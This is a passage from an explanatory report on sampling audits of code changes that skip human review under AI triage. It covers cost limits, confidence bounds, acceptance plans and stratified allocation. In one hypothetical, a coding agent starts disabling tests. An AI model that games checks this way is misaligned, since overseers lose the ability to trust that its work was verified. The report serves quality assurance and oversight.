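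For the same reason, a single limit on all defects works only while the mix of severities stays the same. Suppose that the expensive defects are the ones the company's written standard classes as critical and the cheap ones are those it classes as serious. Review then pays when

(critical rate × $81,000) + (serious rate × $1,000) > $50

where both rates are audited rates. If the auditors find no critical defects, the serious rate can go as high as 5% before review pays, so a limit of 1% is five times too strict. If half of the defects are critical, the average cost is $41,000, and the same limit is about eight times too loose.

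Critical defects therefore need their own limit, which on these figures is 50 ÷ 81,000, or about one change in 1,620. The audit is too small to enforce that limit, because even if critical defects were five times as common, an audit of 299 changes would find none about 40% of the time. The company should investigate every critical defect an audit finds, but it should rely mainly on other protections, such as rules that keep payment and login code out of the skipped pool. It should also count incidents across all 7,800 changes, since people are likely to notice an outage whether or not an auditor read the change that caused it.

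Meta's rules already treat severe harm separately. Some of its AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of edit. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook's changes can skip human review only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, while its revert rate only has to be low. Deming made a similar exception for extreme situations, such as a threat to safety, which he accepted may require inspecting everything, according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*.

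A break-even calculation is also a poor guide to losses that a company couldn't survive. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5,000, but only the first can bankrupt a small company.

### Delay and shared knowledge

The $50 covers only the reviewer's time, but the author also has to wait. After Vercel let low-risk changes skip review, its average time to merge fell by 62%, to 10.9 hours. The median reviewed change there took 1.8 hours longer to merge than the median skipped one. If each hour of delay cost the example company $10, the same gap would add $18 to the cost of a review and raise the limit from 1% to about 1.4%.

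Reviewing all 600 skipped changes at 45 minutes each would also take 450 hours a week, or the full-time work of more than 11 engineers. Some of that time would otherwise go to reviewing riskier code. At Vercel, large high-risk changes waited an average of 24.7 hours for a first review under the old system and 9.0 hours under the new one.

On the other hand, people learn from reviewing code. Rahman and colleagues describe review as a way to transfer knowledge and negotiate responsibility as well as to check quality, and some of Vercel's teams still choose to review low-risk changes for that reason. An outage takes longer to fix when nobody has read the code, so skipping review may raise C over the years.

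Bodkin and colleagues find signs of this loss in AI research, where leading open-source projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Those experiments tested writing code with AI rather than skipping review, so they are only indirect evidence here.

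The company could subtract the value of this learning from the cost of a review. If a review taught its reader something worth $10, the net cost, including $18 for delay, would be $58 and the limit would be 1.16%. Both adjustments are guesses, and the one for delay raises the limit while the one for learning lowers it, so the company keeps the limit at 1%. It can check shared knowledge separately. Bodkin and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI.

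### Other ways to set the limit

Some companies will prefer a standard that doesn't require them to put a price on a defect. One option is parity, which requires skipped changes to be no worse than changes that people reviewed. This is easy to defend to a skeptical manager, and Adams and colleagues make a similar comparison between the revert and incident rates of automatically reviewed changes and those of all others. But parity may be too lenient, because the triage picks out the safest changes, which ought to have far fewer problems than the rest.

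In the running example, 5% of the changes sent to reviewers are defective. If the reviewers catch half of those, 2.5% are still defective when they merge. Parity would allow the same 2.5% escape rate in the skipped pool. At that rate, reviewing the 600 skipped changes would catch $37,500 worth of defects a week for $30,000, so the company would lose $7,500 a week by skipping review, even though it met the parity standard.

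A fairer comparison would send a random sample of low-risk changes to ordinary review before they merge, then count the defects left in that group and in the group that skips review. The difference would directly measure the effect of review. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between defect rates of 1% and 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 4,700 changes in each group.

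Another option is to set the limit at a multiple of a past baseline. Vercel, for example, planned to end its experiment if reverts or rollbacks passed three times their earlier rate. A company can use this as an alarm for sudden deterioration from the first day, but it relies on the old rate having been acceptable. Tripling an audited rate of 0.2% would leave the example company within its 1% limit, while tripling a rate of 0.8% would take it to 2.4%. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the company reset it every quarter, the rate could rise by 20% a quarter and nearly triple in a year and a half without setting off the alarm.

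A company can also decide how much risk it will accept, often called its risk appetite. Meta lets each of its organizations set its own risk-score thresholds this way. Unlike a limit on the rate, a fixed limit on the number of defects still protects users when the volume of code grows. At an audited rate of 1%, the example company's skipped pool contains 6 detectable defects a week, and it would contain 12 if the pool doubled to 1,200 changes. Each review would be as worthwhile as before, but customers would run into twice as many bugs. To keep the limit at 6 a week, the company would have to lower its tolerable rate to 0.5% as the pool doubled, and pay for some reviews that cost more than they save.

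## How many changes to audit

The company has set its limit at 1%. It needs to know how many of the quarter's 7,800 changes that skipped review it must read to say with some confidence that the audited rate is below that limit. The number depends mainly on the limit and on how sure the company wants to be, and little on the size of the pool.

### When every audit is clean

Let p be the audited rate, the share of skipped changes in which an auditor would find a qualifying defect. A randomly drawn change passes its audit with probability 1 − p, and if the pool is large, n such changes all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, a week's 23 audits come back clean 79% of the time, so one clean week is weak evidence that the rate is lower. A hundred audits come back clean 37% of the time, and 299 audits just under 5% of the time.

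So if the company reads 299 changes and finds nothing, either the rate is below 1% or the company has had the kind of luck that comes at most once in twenty tries. To get the number for any other rate, set (1 − p)ⁿ to at most 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so n is about 3 ÷ p. Equivalently, n clean audits rule out rates above about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for interpreting reports of operations with no complications, when the sample is larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only risks above about 3%.

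| Rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Rule of three | Time at 23 a week | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 2.6 weeks | $2,950 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 | 6.5 weeks | $7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 13 weeks | $14,950 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 | 26 weeks | $29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 2.5 years | $149,750 |

The company audits 23 changes a week because of the 1% limit, and halving that limit would double the number of audits. If auditors find no defects in a sample, the result limits only the rate of defects they would catch, so the escape rate is higher if they miss some.

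The 95% means that at most one in twenty companies whose true rate is 1% or more will draw 299 clean changes. The probability that this company's rate is below 1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the audit. Someone with no prior view, who treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would happen to arrive at a similar figure, 95.1%, after 299 clean audits.

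Drawing only from the skipped pool also saves work. An audited rate of 1% in that pool amounts to 0.6% of all the company's changes. If the company sampled from all its changes instead, it would need 498 clean audits to rule out that rate by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, because people would already have reviewed four in ten of the changes it drew.

### When the auditors find something

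At a true defect rate of 1%, 299 audits find three defects on average. Even at 0.5%, they find at least one in 78% of quarters. So the company will usually have to interpret a nonzero count.

The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose the auditors find one defect in 299. The upper bound is the highest rate at which they would still find one or none at least 5% of the time, which is the solution of

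(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 299p(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

or 1.58%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the bound for k defects in n audits. With k = 0 it gives the same answer as the formula for clean samples.

| Defects found in 299 audits | Share of the sample | Exact upper bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.58% | 0.88% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.09% | 1.44% |
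| 3 | 1.00% | 2.57% | 1.95% |

Finding even one defect considerably raises the upper bound on how many the pool could contain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a similar case, with 300 audits from a pool of 70,000. If the auditors find no missed items, they can be 97.5% confident that the pool holds at most 853. Finding one raises that limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

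The last column of the table comes from the formula taught in most introductory statistics courses. The formula adds 1.645 standard errors to p̂, the share of sampled changes with defects. The standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n. If the auditors find no defects, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, and the formula implies that the company can be certain its triage is perfect. If they find one defect, the formula gives 0.88%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it had met its limit.

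The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a symmetric bell curve. The bell curve fits poorly here, even with many audits, because the expected number of defects is small, and a count that averages three and can't fall below zero is lopsided. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the formula puts the bound below 1% whenever the auditors find zero or one defect, which happens 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

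*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests of language models, which often have fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer and colleagues find that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also perform poorly. They perform poorly for a clean audit because resampling 299 clean changes always produces 299 clean changes. The researchers recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones, both of which are easy to compute.

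The Clopper-Pearson bound errs in the other direction and is sometimes higher than it needs to be. Statisticians call it exact because it is too low at most 5% of the time at any true rate and any sample size, but it is often too low less often than that. If the company's true rate is 0.5%, for example, the bound from 299 audits is never too low, because it can't come out below 0.997%.

With three defects, the data fit any rate from about 0.27% to 2.57%, so an upper bound above 1% doesn't show that the rate is above 1%. The auditors would have to find at least seven defects, or 2.3% of the sample, before the company could say with 95% confidence that it was over its limit. If they found one to six, it couldn't say with that confidence whether it was over or under.

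### One week or a whole quarter

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes an infinite pool, but a week's pool holds only 600 changes. Each clean change an auditor reads leaves fewer changes in which an escape could remain, so the audit is more likely to find an escape than the formula implies. The difference is much larger when the sample is a large part of the pool.

Suppose the company wants to rule out six or more detectable escapes among one week's 600 changes. If there are exactly six and the auditors read 235 changes, they find nothing only if all six are among the 365 they didn't read. The probability of that is

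365/600 × 364/599 × 363/598 × 362/597 × 361/596 × 360/595 = 0.0499

If 1% of the pool are escapes, 234 audits would have a 0.0507 chance of missing them all, so 235 is the minimum for keeping that chance below 0.05. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing from a finite pool without replacement and lowers the requirement from 299 audits to 235. That is still 39% of the pool and, at 45 minutes per audit, would occupy more than four engineers full time. If the 23 audits the company actually does each week are all clean, they rule out only 72 or more escapes, a rate of 12%.

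Pooling the quarter's changes takes far fewer audits. Thirteen separate weekly verdicts at the 1% limit would take 3,055 audits, or 235 a week. Ruling out 78 or more escapes among the quarter's 7,800 changes, the same 1% rate, takes 293. The company needs about as many audits for 7,800 changes as for 600 because a random sample's power to reveal a given rate depends mostly on the sample's size.

In return, the company can't tell the defect rate for any particular week. A quarterly rate of 0.9% could mean 0.9% every week, or 0.5% for twelve weeks and 5.7% in the week when somebody broke the triage. The bound still holds when rates vary this way. If auditors read 23 changes from each of 13 equal weekly pools, the chance that all 299 are clean, for a given quarterly rate, is highest when every week has the same rate, so the calculation already covers the worst case. The bound also holds if an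 AI agent repeats one mistake in thirty changes, because the pool is fixed before the company draws from it and the only randomness in the calculation is in the draw.

Pooling requires every change in the quarter to have the same chance of selection. If one week has 300 skipped changes and another has 1,200, drawing 23 from each makes a change in the quieter week four times as likely to be selected. Drawing the same percentage of changes each week avoids this.

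The company makes a bigger assumption when it uses last quarter's result to decide what may skip review next quarter. It assumes that the triage, the coding agents and the mix of work will stay much the same. If the company replaces the triage's model after week seven, it will have 138 audits of the new version by the end of the quarter. Even if all of them are clean, the company can rule out only rates above 2.1%, which is not enough for a 1% limit.

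### Whether a cleverer audit could be smaller

A company that wants to read fewer than 299 changes could let its auditors follow up leads, or decide after each change which one to read next. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's theorem, which limits how much the reviewed changes can help, also applies to these designs.

Let N₀ be the number of skipped changes and m the number of escapes that the audit must rule out. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of passing a pool that has m or more escapes, and β the chance of failing a pool that has none. Then any audit, however it chooses what to read, must on average read at least

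(1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

skipped changes when the pool is perfect. For one week, N₀ is 600 and m is 6. With δ at 5% and β at zero, the minimum is 0.95 × 100, or 95. It is also 95 for the whole quarter, where N₀ is 7,800 and m is 78.

The proof compares a perfect pool with one that has six escapes planted at random. If auditors read T of the 600 changes, the probability that they read at least one planted escape is at most 6T ÷ 600. If they read none, every change they see looks the same as in the perfect pool, so they make the same choices, stop at the same point and pass the pool. An audit of 50 changes would therefore pass the planted pool at least half of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% would take an audit of at least 95 changes.

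The proof's figure of 95 is below the 235 that the simple random sample needs, mostly because one step in the proof is rough. The figure 6T ÷ 600 counts an audit twice if it hits two planted escapes. With the exact probability, the same argument shows that an audit that always passes a perfect pool must include about 235 of the 600 changes on average. A design could use fewer only if it sometimes failed a perfect pool.

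The theorem applies when a company needs a guarantee that holds wherever the escapes are. A company willing to assume the escapes are among the changes a model scores as riskiest can read those first and will probably find more defects per hour. Bodkin and colleagues recommend cues such as risk scores for detecting problems early when failures are rare. But if the auditors read the 50 highest-scoring changes and find nothing, the company learns something about the other 550 only if the scores are accurate.

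### Turning the bound into a pass mark

The company needs to decide before an audit how it will act on the result. Under the simplest rule, it audits 299 changes and passes the triage if none has a defect. In quality engineering terms, this plan has a sample size of 299 and an acceptance number of 0. The company can also allow one defect if it audits 473 changes, or two if it audits 628. In each case, the Clopper-Pearson bound for the largest permitted count is just under 1%, so all three plans give the same protection against passing a triage whose defect rate is at the limit.

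The plans differ greatly in how likely they are to pass a good triage. The table gives each plan's probability of passing a triage for different true audited rates. Plotting a plan's column gives its operating characteristic curve.

| True audited rate | 299 audits, no defects allowed | 473 audits, one allowed | 628 audits, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
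| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The plan that allows no defects would fail the triage in 78% of quarters even if the audited rate were 0.5%, half the limit. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, it would still fail the triage in about 25% of quarters.

Factories have names for the two ends of this curve. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspection by counting defective items, defines the acceptance quality level (AQL) as the highest defect rate that buyer and supplier agree to allow. A batch, or lot, with that rate should nearly always pass, and the chance that it fails is the producer's risk, customarily 5%. The other end is the lot tolerance, also called the rejectable quality level, which is a defect rate so high that a lot should hardly ever pass. The chance that such a lot passes is the consumer's risk, customarily 10%.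 For the company, the producer is the team that runs the triage, and the consumers are the people who use the product.

The company's 1% limit serves as the lot tolerance, with a consumer's risk of 5%, which is stricter than the factory custom. The choice of sample size then determines the AQL, the audited rate at which the triage passes 95% of the time. Under the 299-audit plan, which allows no defects, the AQL is 0.017%, or about one change in 5,800, so passing reliably requires a rate far below the 1% limit. Plans that allow one or two defects have AQLs of 0.075% and 0.13%, respectively.

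Whether the larger plans are worth the money depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the company responds by having people review all 600 changes a week for the next quarter. At an audited rate of 0.1%, those reviews would cost $30,000 a week and save $3,000, wasting $351,000 over the quarter. The 299-audit plan has a 26% chance of triggering these reviews, for an expected loss of about $91,000. The 473-audit plan costs $8,700 more in audits but reduces the expected loss to about $29,000. The 628-audit plan costs a further $7,750 and reduces the expected loss by about another $20,000. So a company that expects its triage to be very good should usually pay for a plan that tolerates a defect or two. If it expects a rate near 1%, the choice matters less, because reviewing every change breaks even at that rate.

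No practical audit plan can reliably distinguish a defect rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. To pass a triage at 0.5% and fail one at 1%, each 95% of the time, the company would need about 3,100 audits from a large pool, more than ten quarters' worth, and would pass the triage if they found no more than 22 defects. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example of how quickly the required sample grows as the two rates get closer. For a lot of 500 items, a plan that passes 95% of lots at 5% defective and about 20% of lots at 15% defective needs a sample of 51. If the worse rate is 8% instead of 15%, the sample rises to 226, nearly half of the lot.

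The company can audit fewer changes on average by sampling in two stages. For example, it could audit 330 changes, pass the triage if they are all clean, and fail it if two or more have defects. If exactly one does, it audits 217 more and passes the triage only if those are all clean. A triage with a 1% defect rate still passes just 5% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate passes 91% of the time, almost as often as with 473 audits. At the lower rate, the company audits about 382 changes on average instead of 473. The drawbacks are extra bookkeeping and a possible delay, since the second batch would take one engineer about four weeks of full-time work.

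The company has to plan the second stage before it sees the first result. If it starts with the 299-audit plan and decides to extend the sample to 473 and allow one defect only after finding one, a triage with a 1% defect rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024), which covers audits of federal agencies, auditors may not add items to a failed sample and then judge the total by the original tables, and they should generally consult a sampling specialist before adding any.

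Testing several versions of the triage creates a similar problem. If the company audits ten candidate settings at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bad setting passes could be as high as 50%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that keeping the total risk at 5% takes 528 clean audits per setting instead of 299. They also show a way to use the full 5% for each test. The company orders the settings from strictest to loosest, so that each setting lets the same changes skip review as the previous one, plus more. It sets a limit on escapes as a share of all changes, a share that can only rise as more changes skip review. It tests the strictest setting first, continues until one fails, and adopts the last one that passed.

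### Sample sizes in compliance audits

Corporate compliance auditors probably look at only about 25 items when they check access controls or expense approvals, so people who have been through such an audit may find 299 absurd. But 25 clean items rule out only defect rates above 11.3% at 95% confidence. If 5% of the changes in a skipped pool had detectable defects, five times the company's limit, 25 audits would all come back clean 28% of the time.

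GAO's samples are larger, though still far short of 299. For a test of a control, such as whether someone approved each invoice, the auditor chooses one of these plans, all designed for 90% confidence that no more than 5% of items deviate from the rule:

| Sample size | Deviations allowed |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

GAO's minimum sample for testing whether transactions comply with the law is 32 items if the agency's own controls seem effective (80% confidence) and 58 if they don't (95% confidence). The formula gives 58.4 items for 95% confidence, so 58 items with no violations provide slightly less. GAO's tables are meant for populations of more than 5,000, but GAO notes that a smaller population makes little difference unless the sample is more than a tenth of it.

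These numbers are small because auditors accept a rate of 5% and have other evidence. GAO explains that it generally uses 90% confidence for controls because the auditor also interviews staff, watches the process and checks the account balances directly. GAO counts broken rules, so the closer parallel in code is the misroute, a change that the triage passed against its own rules. If the company accepted 5% of skipped changes being misrouted, two weeks of audits (46 in total) with no misroutes would meet GAO's standard.

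Bodkin and colleagues propose small samples for a different purpose. In their audits of whether engineers understand their own AI-assisted work, a single failure triggers closer scrutiny, so they calculate how many audits give a good chance of finding at least one failure. They assume random selection and independent failures. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last is calculated with the same formula.

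| True failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter are almost certain to reveal a problem, and Bodkin and colleagues reasonably call that a modest budget. At a rate of 5%, they need 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding one. This matches GAO's 45 items because the calculation is the same. If a sample would probably have caught a problem, finding none gives some assurance that the problem isn't there. But a widespread loss of understanding could plausibly reach 25% of a laboratory's projects, while the company is looking for a rate of 1%. At that rate, it needs three weeks of audits to have an even chance of seeing its first defect.

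### Defects too rare to sample

Suppose one skipped change in 100,000 is catastrophic, for example because it deletes customers' data and the backups with it. The company merges about 31,200 changes a year without review, so it would expect such a change roughly every three years. To show that the rate is lower than that, it would need about 300,000 clean audits, which would take 250 years at 23 a week. Even if auditors read every skipped change, they would need nearly ten years to reach that number.

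To be 95% sure that a quarter's pool contains no catastrophic changes, auditors have to read 95% of the pool, whatever its size, because a single bad change is equally likely to be anywhere in it. For the company's quarter, that means reading 7,410 of the 7,800 changes, which would cost $370,500.

Under the break-even rule, reviewing every change at $50 each pays for itself if one change in 100,000 has a defect that would cost more than $5 million and that a reviewer would recognize. Losing every customer's data could easily cost that much. The risk might therefore be large enough to justify bringing back review for all 600 changes a week, but the company's 299 audits had only a 0.3% chance of including such a defect.

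## Dividing the sample among kinds of change

The company knows a good deal about each skipped change before auditing it. For example, a new rule for rounding refunds is much more likely to be wrong than a corrected spelling in a help page. Auditors can use this knowledge by sorting the skipped changes into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. This can make the estimate of the overall escape rate more precise for the same number of audits, and it can show which kinds of change should go back to human reviewers. But a sample designed for precision can be poorly suited to proving that the triage is within its limit, so the company has to decide what the audit is for before dividing the sample.

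### Which groupings help

Grouping helps only if escape rates differ between the groups. The company must know the group of every change on its list, including those it won't audit, and must fix the groups in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees all depend on settling the audit rule before anyone looks at the results. Auditors who chose the groups afterwards could put an inconvenient defect in a tiny group of its own, where it would barely affect the overall result.

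A company can start by dividing the sample by type of change. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched 23,333 file edits by AI agents in open-source Python projects for breaking changes, such as renaming a function that other code may call. They found one in 2.7% of edits that fixed bugs, 2.9% of those that added features, 6.7% of refactoring edits and 9.4% of routine chores. The search counted a renamed function even if nothing else called it, so these aren't escape rates. But the higher rate for refactoring than for bug fixes or new features gives a company reason to doubt triage that treats refactoring as low-risk, as Vercel's does.

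People showed roughly the opposite pattern, with breaking changes in 7.7% of their feature edits and 4.4% of their refactoring. So grouping changes by type works better if the groups also separate human authors from bots. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's triage further divides bots into scripts that make a fully specified edit and scripts that use a language model, whose output varies with the surrounding code. It also keeps a separate record for each runbook, so one runbook may lose permission to skip review while another that makes identical edits keeps it.

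Grouping changes by area of the code can also be useful, though changes to the riskiest areas should never skip human review. Changes can also be grouped by size, which is easy to measure and matters because a defect is harder to spot in a 400-line change than in a four-line one.

A company can group changes by the triage's own risk score, but scores don't always separate good changes from bad. In the data that Ferdous and colleagues used, 99.9% of the AI agents' pull requests had confidence scores of 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. The rates of breaking changes at those scores were 3.9%, 4.0% and 3.2%, so grouping by confidence would have achieved little. A score is more useful when the company moves its threshold. Meta once relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. A company that does this should put the newly admitted changes in their own group, because it has no audit record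 for them.

Auditors should also start a new group when the triage or the coding agent gets a new version. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that the share of AI agents' pull requests that introduced bugs fell significantly from one quarter to the next. Better models or developers' growing familiarity with AI-written code may explain the fall. Whatever the cause, an average over both quarters would not have matched the rate in either one.

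Using all six groupings at once would leave hardly any audits in each group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which AI outputs people should judge. In one test, spreading 100 human judgments over 40 groups, 30 of which received only two each, gave a less accurate estimate than using 20 groups. For 299 audits of rare defects, three to five groups are probably enough.

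### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Suppose the company sorts its 600 weekly skipped changes into three groups and auditors find every defect, so the audited rate equals the escape rate. The overall escape rate in this example is 0.72%, a little below the 1% in earlier examples.

| Kind of change | Changes a week | Escape rate | Escapes a week | Proportional audits | Neyman audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
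| Documentation and tests | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 149 | 70 |
| Dependency and configuration updates | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 100 | 104 |
| Small logic changes | 100 | 3% | 3 | 50 | 125 |
| All | 600 | 0.72% | 4.3 | 299 | 299 |

For each group, let W be its share of the pool, n the number of audits and k the number of defects found. The stratified estimate of the escape rate is the sum over the groups of

W × k ÷ n

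If p is the group's true escape rate, the standard error of the estimate is the square root of the sum of

W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

This ignores a small correction for the finite pool, which would lower the errors below by about 0.01 points.

Under proportional allocation, each group's share of the audits equals its share of the pool. The standard error is then 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for 299 changes drawn at random from the whole pool. Stratifying gains almost nothing here because it removes only the luck in how many audits fall in each group. Chance still determines whether those audits find one of the rare defects.

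Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, published a better rule in 1934. One more audit in a group reduces the squared standard error by about W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n². If that figure is higher for logic changes than for documentation, moving an audit from documentation to logic makes the estimate more precise. The best allocation is the one at which the figure is the same for every group, which happens when n is proportional to

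W × √(p(1 − p))

For the three groups, this comes to 0.0158, 0.0235 and 0.0284, which divides the 299 audits into 70, 104 and 125. The standard error falls to 0.39 points. Proportional allocation would need about 457 audits for the same precision. Logic changes have 30 times the escape rate of documentation and test changes, but under Neyman's rule an auditor is only about five times as likely to read a given logic change, because the rule uses the square root of the escape rate. If audits take longer in one group than another, the company should also divide each group's figure by the square root of the time per audit.

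Findings from the Neyman sample need to be weighted to estimate the escape rate. On average, the sample finds 4.3 defects in 299 audits, twice as many as the proportional one, because it includes a larger share of the kinds of change where defects are more common. A manager who divided defects by audits would report an escape rate of 1.5% and wrongly conclude that the triage had exceeded its 1% limit. With the correct weights, the same findings give an average estimate of 0.72%.

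### When nobody knows the rates

Neyman's rule uses the escape rates that the audit is meant to discover. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They took answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to about 8,000 multiple-choice questions and grouped them by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when each group got an equal number of checks, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman's rule with the true rates supplied.

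Proportional allocation captured nearly all of the benefit and required no knowledge of the rates. Equal allocation did worse than a simple random sample of 200 with no grouping, which would have an error of about 2.8 points. The model was highly confident about most questions, so equal allocation put too many checks on the few questions in the small groups.

These results don't carry over directly to code review. GPT-5.5 got 19.5% of the questions wrong, 27 times the 0.72% rate in the company's code example. The quantity √(p(1 − p)) changes slowly when errors are common, so Neyman's rule cut the standard error by only 2% on the questions. The quantity changes much faster when errors are rare, and the rule cuts the standard error by 19% in the code example. Equal allocation also does well there, with a standard error of 0.40 points, because the smallest group happens to have the most escapes.

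But rare defects also make the rates harder to guess. Suppose the company trusts the table above and audits 70 documentation and test changes, but 1.5% of all such changes are defective, perhaps because a coding agent has started disabling tests. The standard error would be 0.80 points under the Neyman allocation and 0.68 under the proportional one. The company would also have a 35% chance of finding no defects among the 70 and keeping its mistaken belief.

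Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they used an automatic score's confidence to set the allocation. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the score rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly good, which cut the group's share from 25 human checks to five, but people approved only 77% of those answers. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation within groups. For a code audit, the equivalent mistake would be to stop auditing the changes with the highest triage confidence.

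A company could instead learn the rates from a small pilot. Choi and colleagues check ten items from each group, add half an error and half a correct answer to each tally so that no group appears perfect, and use the results to allocate the remaining checks. But with the code example's rates, the 30 pilot audits would find no errors 69% of the time. In those cases, every group would have the same estimated rate, and Neyman's rule would give roughly the proportional allocation.

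*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that revises the allocation as results arrive and keeps sampling groups whose rates are still uncertain. The estimate then has to account for how earlier results affected later sample sizes. Choi and colleagues do this by treating the pilot items as known and using only the later checks to estimate the rest. The previous year's audits are a simpler source of rates for the company, provided the triage and the coding agents haven't changed much.

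### What a clean sample proves

So far, the aim has been to estimate the escape rate. The company also wants to show that the rate is below 1%, and Neyman's rule does worse than proportional allocation for this.

Suppose all 299 audits find nothing wrong. If the sample was proportional, the company can ignore the groups and use the single-sample bound of 1%. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ still gives a safe bound when rates differ between groups, just as it does when they differ between weeks. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

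Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the groups' escape rates, W₁, W₂ and W₃ their shares of the pool, and p the overall rate. A proportional sample of n audits has nW₁ in the first group, nW₂ in the second and nW₃ in the third. The probability that all of them are clean is

(1 − p₁)^(nW₁) × (1 − p₂)^(nW₂) × (1 − p₃)^(nW₃)

This is the nth power of

(1 − p₁)^W₁ × (1 − p₂)^W₂ × (1 − p₃)^W₃

which is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' clean shares. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which here is

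W₁(1 − p₁) + W₂(1 − p₂) + W₃(1 − p₃) = 1 − p

So the probability of a clean sample is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, with equality only if all the groups have the same rate. A pool with an overall rate of 1% yields 299 clean audits less than 5% of the time, no matter how the escapes are spread among the groups. Rounding the group sizes to whole numbers makes no practical difference. A 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding extends the result to samples with a few defects, so the bounds of 1.58% for one defect and 2.09% for two also hold for a proportional sample.

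The proof fails for the Neyman sample, which includes too few changes to documentation and tests. If 4.2% of those changes were defective and the other two groups had no defects, the overall rate would be 2.1%, and 70 audits of them would find nothing 5% of the time. A Neyman sample with no defects therefore can't rule out any overall rate below 2.1%.

A company gets a much worse figure if it calculates a separate bound for each group and adds them up, weighted by the groups' shares of the pool. For all three bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must hold with about 98.3% confidence. *SemReuse* (2026), which describes a way to check stored answers to database queries, divides its error allowance among groups in the same way. For a clean Neyman sample, the bounds are 5.7%, 3.9% and 3.2%, and their weighted sum is 4.7%.

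| Division of 299 audits | Standard error | Bound if clean, groups taken together | Bound if clean, groups bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (149, 100, 50) | 0.48 points | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Equal (100, 100, 99) | 0.40 points | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Neyman (70, 104, 125) | 0.39 points | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The last column is high for every allocation, even the proportional one, because adding the three groups' bounds allows for bad luck in all of them at once. The chance that three separate samples all miss what they should have found is far below 5%, so the total is higher than it needs to be. *SemReuse* avoids part of this excess by pooling the groups expected to contain no answers and drawing one sample from the pool.

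### One limit or several

If the company has one decision to make, such as whether to keep the triage running, it needs only one bound. It should then use proportional allocation and calculate the bound from the whole sample. Dividing the sample this way still gives each kind of change its share of the audits, and it does not reduce confidence in the bound.

The company needs separate results for each group if it would treat the groups differently, as it should in this example. The overall escape rate of 0.72% is within the limit, but the rate for logic changes is 3%. Reviewing all 100 logic changes each week would cost $5,000 and catch three defects that would otherwise cost a total of $15,000. The other 500 changes have an escape rate of 0.26% and should keep skipping review. If the company looked only at the overall rate, it would let logic changes keep skipping review too, and lose a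 net $10,000 a week.

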